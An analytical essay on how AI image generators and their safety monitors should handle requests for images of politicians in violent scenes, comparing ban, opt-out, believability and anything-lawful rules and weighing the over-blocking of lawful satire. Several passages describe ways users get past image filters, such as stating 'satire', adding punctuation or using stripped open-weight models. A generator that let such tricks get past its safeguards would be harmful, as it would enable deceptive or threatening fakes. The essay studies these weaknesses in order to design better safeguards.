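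The monitor that checks OpenAI's pictures considers intent, and OpenAI's September test results give some idea of how well the whole system handles cases where intent matters. The system failed most often in the category "nonviolent & violent wrongdoing", where the Sunburst version let through forbidden pictures for 2.86 percent of prompts, more than twice its overall rate. This is plausible, because whether a picture assists a crime often depends on plans that the picture doesn't show. In the extremism category, which is probably closest to incitement, Sunburst let no forbidden pictures through. But the percentages for that category are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, and a system that failed on 7 percent of such prompts would still have about a one in seventeen chance of a perfect score.

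### Whether the user's explanation should count

Anybody can type "this is satire" at the end of a prompt. If adding the phrase got images past a filter that would otherwise refuse them, hoaxers would soon learn to use it. Guilty and innocent users would then type it about equally often, so it would barely change the odds in the earlier calculation.

Most Oversight Board members in the two-buttons case thought that satire loses some of its effect if people have to state their intent, and The Onion made a similar argument about parody labels. This objection hardly applies to a private explanation to an image generator, because viewers never see the prompt. The Board also recommended letting users who appeal against a removal tell Facebook that their post was satire. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* traces its work on that option to the same case. An explanation is useful on appeal because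 a reviewer can compare it with the post, its caption and its replies, whereas a generator has nothing to compare it with.

An explanation still has some value, and a specific one is harder to invent than a bare label such as "satire." "It's for a piece about his vote on the policing bill, and the headline will be about the vote" can be checked against the news, and it indicates what the picture should look like. If the user then posts the picture as breaking news, the senator's lawyers can cite the explanation as a broken promise. A user with a paid account in his own name has reason to care about that, but one with a throwaway account doesn't.

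The provider can also offer a version that would suit an honest user better than a liar, such as an obvious caricature of the scene or a picture that includes the headline about the vote. Many satirists would accept, but a hoaxer gains nothing from an image that nobody will believe. The test is unfair to deadpan parodists, who want viewers to be fooled for a moment, and it doesn't identify users who want to frighten somebody, because a drawn threat can also frighten.

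The main alternative is to ignore the user's purpose and ask how a reasonable viewer would take the finished picture. American courts do something similar when they decide whether a picture makes a factual claim, and Meta and the Oversight Board did it in the Biden case. The Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* took the same approach to a doctored video shared after the extradition of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. The Board thought the video needed a label because it could deceive people about an important public matter.

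Judging the picture rather than the user's intent has large practical advantages for a provider. A monitor can examine the picture directly but has to guess what the user intends. Two people who ask for the same picture get the same answer, however they explain the request. A company can also check its judgement by showing sample pictures to ordinary people and counting how many believe them, which it can't do with guesses about intentions. Because a refusal isn't a punishment, the provider doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. It can refuse a lifelike picture of a senator committing murder while accepting that most people who ask for one are joking.

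Viewers react to a whole post, but the monitor checks only the picture. A reasonable viewer may see the picture as satire under a headline about the vote, but as evidence under the words "leaked police video". The provider therefore has to guess how the picture will be posted. If it assumes no caption, it will refuse some satire that would have been clear in context. If it assumes the headline the user promised, it is again trusting the user's explanation. Assuming no caption is safer for photorealistic scenes, because other people can copy the picture without its headline even when the original user is honest.

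A monitor that judges the picture alone also misses meanings that only the victim understands, such as the blue dress in the videos sent to Caitlin Roper. To catch such threats, it has to check what the user supplied, such as photographs of the victim, and whether he keeps requesting pictures of the same woman. These are clues about intent, but the monitor can act on them without deciding exactly what he plans to do.

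A user might plan to incite violence by sending a crude cartoon to armed friends with an address and a time. Neither a reasonable viewer of the cartoon nor a detector that had only the request would see anything alarming. If he writes those details in the prompt, the provider should take them seriously whatever style of drawing he asks for. Refusing the cartoon would do little to reduce the danger, because he can send the same message without a picture.

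## Which rule handles the hard requests best

A provider can judge a finished picture more reliably than it can judge the person who asked for it, but it still needs a rule about which pictures to make. Most of the public debate concerns four possible rules. A provider could refuse to depict real politicians at all, depict anyone who hasn't opted out, depict politicians unless viewers would think the picture is real or it urges violence, or make anything lawful. Companies' policies combine these rules, which makes it hard to tell which one causes a given refusal, so it helps to test each rule alone.

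### Who defends each rule

OpenAI's old block on public figures in DALL·E came close to the first rule. It covered only prominent political figures until OpenAI extended it to reduce the risk of deceptive images, according to *New DALL-E content sharing policy*. Today, campaigners for consent come closest to this position. Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, responded to Grok's undressing of women and children by arguing for a "right not to be generated". Public Citizen objected to Sora 2 partly because users had made deepfakes of living people, such as the actor Bryan Cranston, without their consent. Neither was mainly concerned with political cartoons, but a consent rule would ban nearly all images of politicians committing violence, since few politicians would approve them.

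Joanne Jang of OpenAI defended an opt-out policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, partly because she wanted the same policy to apply to everyone regardless of status. People can use an opt-out list without approving of it. Two large talent agencies opted their clients out of Sora 2 in October 2025, and one called the app "exploitation, not innovation", according to Fortune (2025).

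No single group advocates the believability rule, which refuses convincing fakes and calls for violence. The deepfake monitors come closest, because NewsGuard, like Ahmed and Doyle, tests whether generators will illustrate false claims. Some free-expression groups could probably accept the rule too. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, criticises chatbots for refusing lawful requests but calls safeguards against misuse such as inciting violence "natural and necessary", provided that companies define them clearly and keep them proportionate. It studied text, so it hasn't endorsed any rule for pictures.

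California's AB 2839 used a similar test, covering media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", as the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quotes it. Judge Mendez struck the law down, but a company can still apply the test to its own product.

Reason's essay *Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost* argues that AI tools should make anything lawful that users request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, also published the essay in February 2025. It proposes punishing harmful acts, such as fraud, instead of restricting the tools people use to speak. It also cites the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh, who wants software to return to "user sovereignty", as when word processors let people type whatever they wanted.

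Other critics of regulation are less clearly on this side. When Meta withdrew its feature for putting Instagram users into pictures, David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took it as evidence that the market should police such tools instead of the government, according to the institute's *Meta’s AI Image Tool Pullback*. His view would allow a provider to ban images of politicians because customers complained, or to ban nothing.

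### Six requests

Six requests show how the rules differ. One user wants a newspaper-style cartoon of the president knocking out a rival in a boxing ring. Another wants a photorealistic picture of a senator shooting a protester, and a third wants the same picture but adds "for my satire site". A history teacher wants a picture of the July 1804 duel in which Vice President Aaron Burr fatally shot Alexander Hamilton, the first secretary of the treasury. A fifth user wants a picture of a current candidate hanging from a noose beside the election date. The last wants a realistic video of a party leader telling supporters to attack a named building.

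The table applies each rule literally. It assumes that the provider knows only what is in the request and that "lawful" refers to American law.

| Request | No real politicians | Allowed unless opted out | Allowed unless believable or urging violence | Anything lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing cartoon | Refuse | Make, unless either politician has opted out | Make | Make |
| Photorealistic senator shooting a protester | Refuse | Make, unless the senator has opted out | Refuse the photograph, offer a drawing | Make |
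| The same, "for my satire site" | Refuse | Make, unless the senator has opted out | Refuse the photograph, offer a drawing | Make |
| Burr and Hamilton | Refuse | Make | Make | Make |
| Candidate hanged beside the election date | Refuse | Make, unless the candidate has opted out | Refuse | Probably make |
| Video of a leader ordering an attack | Refuse | Make, unless the leader has opted out | Refuse | Make, unless the prompt reveals a plan |

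The ban is the easiest rule to apply, and it stops all three of the most dangerous pictures. But it also stops a lesson about the duel, and it stops the cartoon, which is the kind of political comment that courts in the United States and Europe protect most readily. Limiting the ban to living politicians would allow the duel, but also a fake film of John F. Kennedy shooting someone, which could pass as newly discovered footage. The believability rule allows the duel and blocks the fake film without any cut-off date. Nobody could photograph a duel in 1804, so even a lifelike picture of it can't pass as a real photograph.

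The opt-out rule gives the strangest results, because they depend on who has signed up. If the president has opted out and the party leader hasn't, the provider refuses the boxing cartoon but makes the video of the leader ordering an attack. Only the person depicted can opt out, though the people in the building have the most to fear from the video. The rule works slightly better for the hanged candidate, because the person depicted is also the person at risk, but a first-time candidate for a town council has probably never heard of the opt-out list.

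The lawful rule has a different problem because the law mostly punishes what people do with a picture. Defamation requires somebody else to see it, and incitement depends on the audience and the timing. When a user makes the request, nobody has seen the picture yet, so a provider that refused only unlawful pictures would refuse almost none of these. It would also need to decide whose law applies. Posting the noose picture could get someone into legal trouble in Germany, where a court convicted a party chairman over the "Hang the Greens!" posters, but much less easily in Texas.

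The believability rule treats the two requests for the senator's picture alike, because the words "for my satire site" don't change what a stranger would see. This is hard on the honest owner of a satire site, but less so than a flat refusal, since he can still have the scene as a drawing.

The believability rule is weakest on the noose request, because the picture can urge violence even if nobody believes the candidate is dead. It could mean that voters will defeat him at the polls, and people have long hanged politicians in effigy as a form of protest. But the date beside the body can also look like a deadline, and viewers can't ask the maker what he meant. If the candidate is Black, the picture also recalls lynching. Refusing seems right, mainly because the user can easily show a political defeat in other ways, such as by burying the candidate under a pile of ballots.

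Of the four, the believability rule handles these requests best, but it has one serious gap: it doesn't consider who the victim is. If a user uploads a photo of a real activist and asks for a cartoon of the senator shooting her, nobody will think the drawing records a real event, and it may not urge anyone to do anything, but she could still find it frightening. Madung's argument for consent is much stronger for her than for the senator, since she holds no office and hasn't run for one. A sensible version of the rule would therefore require consent before showing a private person as the victim, in any style.

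### Between yes and no

The simplest compromise is to draw the scene as a caricature. OpenAI adopted this in one area on October 20, 2026, when it announced that requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting would now produce "cartoonified" illustrations instead of photorealistic ones, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This is meant to reduce the risk that viewers take an imagined scene for "documentary evidence" while leaving room for social commentary. OpenAI's bans on election interference and on discouraging people from voting still apply to the cartoons.

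Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, saw a real attempt to find a middle way but thought it added only a little friction. As OpenAI describes it, the measure is also narrow. A picture of poll workers burning ballots would come out as a cartoon, but one of a senator shooting a protester might not, because it has nothing to do with voting. The same treatment would suit the senator's picture just as well. A determined hoaxer could ask another generator to turn the cartoon into a photographic version, but would at least have to take that extra step.

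Caricature doesn't make the noose request any safer, and it helps only a little with the attack video. Even if the leader is animated, he still gives the order in a convincing synthetic voice, and someone can extract the audio and pass it off as a real recording. If the user wants to mock the leader's rhetoric, the provider could write a sketch in which the leader orders an attack on something absurd.

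A visible label inside the picture is another option, but free-speech advocates dislike it. Aaron Terr of FIRE, an American group that defends free expression, compared California's compulsory label to making a comedian announce each joke. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* also argues that labels make honest users look deceptive and make unlabelled fakes more credible, because people will assume that anything without a label is real. The German Instagram experiment found a small effect on the credibility of unlabelled pictures. Both arguments concern laws that would bind everybody, and they are weaker against one company that labels its own pictures.

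Invisible marks are a poor substitute for now. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, even their own. OpenAI is previewing a public tool that checks files for the company's marks, but it helps only if someone already suspects the picture.

Visible labels can fail too, since anyone can crop out a small "AI" in the corner. Text across the middle of the image would be harder to remove, and it could also contain the joke. For the satire-site request, the model could draw a mock magazine cover with a line about the policing bill across the senator's chest. The line has to make a point about his vote, because one like "Senator opens fire on protester" would turn the picture into a fake news report, however large the type.

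Some systems remove the politician's identity and draw the rest. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, found that OpenAI did this automatically in DALL·E 3. Every prompt they sent named a politician, but only 1 percent of the rewritten prompts still did, and most of those referred to JD Vance as "a man named Vance". A prompt about the Minnesota governor Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one about "a Caucasian male politician". Otherwise the rewritten prompts stayed very close to the originals.

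Replacing a real politician with an unnamed one is excellent protection against deepfakes but nearly useless for satire, because a picture of a generic senator shooting a protester has no identifiable target. GZERO's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* describes a more polite version from 2025, in which ChatGPT declined to draw a cartoon of Trump and offered a fictional or stylised character instead, so the user at least knew what was being changed.

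It makes more sense to remove the protester's identity than the senator's. The model could keep the senator as a caricature and give the protester an invented face. The criticism of his vote would remain, and no private person would see herself shot.

The provider can also ask a question, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change the picture. It could ask the satire-site user "What should the headline say?" because the model can put the answer into the image. Asking "Is this meant to be about him losing?" could lead the model to replace the hanged candidate with the pile of ballots. For the attack video, asking whether the user means any harm is pointless, since no answer would make the clip safe to release. Questions also annoy people, so a provider should probably not ask anything about the boxing cartoon.

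### Whether politicians should have a veto

Reason's essay criticizes proposed laws on the use of people's likenesses with the example of a user who would need permission from Donald Trump or Kamala Harris to make a satirical cartoon of them. The objection applies equally well to a company's opt-out list. The politicians most likely to sign up are presumably those who most resent mockery.

In practice politicians may rarely use the veto. Soon after OpenAI created its list, an article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), said that Australian politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know that they could. Later that year the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. ChatGPT's image tool depicted about half of them, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor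 of New York, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). The test can't show whether the others had opted out or a filter had blocked the images for another reason. This is another objection to the list, since a satirist who gets a refusal can't tell whether a politician's opt-out caused it.

Jang's reluctance to let OpenAI rank people by importance makes sense for influencers or the relatives of celebrities, but hardly for a senator, because holding or seeking public office is a matter of record. Bernice King drew a similar distinction when she objected to the Sora videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., noting that he was not an elected official.

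The backlash against Meta's Instagram feature doesn't support the opt-out rule for politicians either. It united groups as different as Public Citizen and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but they were defending ordinary account holders, who had never agreed to be used as material for AI images. A rule that required consent from private people but gave office-holders no veto over plainly unreal pictures would answer both complaints.

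### Who gains from bans and from permissive rules

A ban on AI images of politicians restricts some satirists more than others. A television programme can hire actors and animators, and a newspaper can pay a cartoonist, but someone with a joke about the mayor and no drawing skills needs the generator to make the picture. Defenders of a ban can fairly answer that satire flourished for centuries without AI and that anyone can write a joke or draw a stick figure, but this is no reason to withhold the boxing cartoon, which the same person could have published if they drew better.

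Permissive rules have the opposite problem, because powerful people use them too. According to CJR, in one week in the autumn of 2025, Trump mocked Democratic leaders with an AI video that critics called racist, Gavin Newsom posted clips portraying JD Vance as oafish, and Andrew Cuomo released a campaign advertisement full of AI scenes of himself. Newsom had signed California's laws against political deepfakes a year earlier. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia journalism professor, saw hypocrisy in politicians helping to normalise something that malicious people would later exploit.

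A provider can't solve this by refusing officials, because it often doesn't know that a user works for one, and a governor's office can easily use another tool. Rules about the scale of use are more promising. OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against candidates, including images and video, but lets campaigns use its tools for tasks such as planning and translation. That ban restricts a party's media operation more than a citizen making one cartoon.

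Regulations in Michigan and other states may also make no difference to what people see, according to *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026).

The believability rule gives neither officials nor their opponents an advantage, since each can make a cartoon of the other. The private-victim condition matters more when officials make the images, because they can reach millions of people. It would still let a party generate a drawing of its leader punching a rival leader, but a provider that recognised Harry Sisson's face in the jet video would have had to ask for his consent.

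### Testing for political bias

Someone has to decide whether viewers would believe a picture or whether it urges violence, and any such judgement can favour one side. Older evidence about text gives some support to this concern. A 2024 study quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* found that chatbots refused more than 40 percent of its prompts and would often argue one side of an issue but not the other. The Future of Free Speech found fewer refusals in 2025. Volokh worries more broadly, in remarks published by the Hoover Institution, that AI companies' economic power could become political power and that outsiders can't easily see this happening.

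A provider can check its system for bias by swapping the parties in a request such as "a Republican senator shoots a Democratic protester", keeping every other word the same, and comparing how often the system refuses each version. A complete test would also swap the attacker and the victim, because a filter might block images of one party's politicians as killers and the other's as victims.

Greene and colleagues used part of this method. They made 400 prompts from 200 headlines about eight American leaders and sent them to three image services every week from August to November 2024. When a leader had too few headlines, they took one about the party's presidential candidate and changed the name, so that a Harris rally in Wisconsin became a Walz rally. A party swap also changes the name, but to that of a politician from the other party.

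The results show how easily a careless test could mislead. When OpenAI's system blocked a prompt, it blocked a reworded version with the same meaning only 25 percent of the time. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, then suddenly blocked about 64 percent of the same prompts, with no clear change in its stated policy. Someone who tested prompts about Democrats just before that jump and prompts about Republicans just after it could have found a huge bias that didn't exist.

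The test therefore needs many requests, with varied wordings and simultaneous runs. If a system refuses 20 percent of requests about one party and 30 percent about the other, a tester needs roughly 290 requests per party for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. A gap between 20 and 25 percent requires nearly 1,100 per party. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* makes the same point about randomness, and the organization's study of how three generators depict politicians used 8,700 images.

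A system that refuses every request has equal refusal rates for both sides, so the provider also has to publish how many legitimate cartoons it refuses for each side. Unequal rates can be fair, because a noose means something different beside a Black candidate, and a picture of a politician bleeding means something different the day after somebody shot at him. If the rates differ, the provider should examine the individual decisions before it adjusts anything.

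Providers can test for bias by swapping the politician's country as well as the party. OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026) summarises an Oversight Board study which found that major chatbots were more likely to refuse criticism of leaders in restrictive countries, such as China and Saudi Arabia. If image generators behave similarly, a system that treats Republicans and Democrats identically could still refuse a cartoon of a Saudi prince that it would draw of a Danish minister, and a provider that tested only American parties would miss the difference.

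### Whether refusing achieves anything

Some developers release their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download these open-weight models and remove their safeguards. If a hoaxer can get the senator's picture that way, ChatGPT's refusal may inconvenience only people who would have used the picture honestly.

Greene and colleagues reply that the average person lacks the skill or hardware to adapt an open model, and that ordinary users, not influence campaigns, produce most misleading political content on social media. They add that even Russian and Iranian operations have used OpenAI's tools. Ahmed describes a more recent Iranian operation, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, that used ChatGPT to invent journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real outlets.

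The same study weakens the part of the reply about skill. One of the three services, StarryAI, ran a modified version of an open model on its own computers and offered it through a website, so customers needed no special hardware or technical knowledge. It blocked none of the 7,200 prompts. Greene and colleagues also accept that their argument will weaken as open models improve and run on ordinary computers.

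Users can also get past filters without turning to open models. In 2024 Midjourney still made misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in half of the tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, although the company had promised to block images of both men. Adding punctuation to the prompt was sometimes enough to get past the filter, according to the center's *AI election misinformation*.

A refusal therefore causes delay and inconvenience. This probably matters most for people acting on impulse, such as someone angry about the morning's news who would have posted a fake within five minutes but won't spend an evening looking for another tool. It matters very little for a state-backed operation or a man who has been sending death threats for months.

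If refusals prevent less harm than they seem to, a rule that blocks many requests is harder to justify. The ban on politicians blocks the boxing cartoon and the history lesson, and a hoaxer can get around it. The believability rule blocks only the photograph, the noose and the video, and the model can usually offer an alternative to the first two. The open-weight objection is weakest against refusing the attack video. A convincing clip of a leader naming a building as a target can do its damage within an hour of being posted, so even a short delay helps, and almost nobody needs that clip for a joke.
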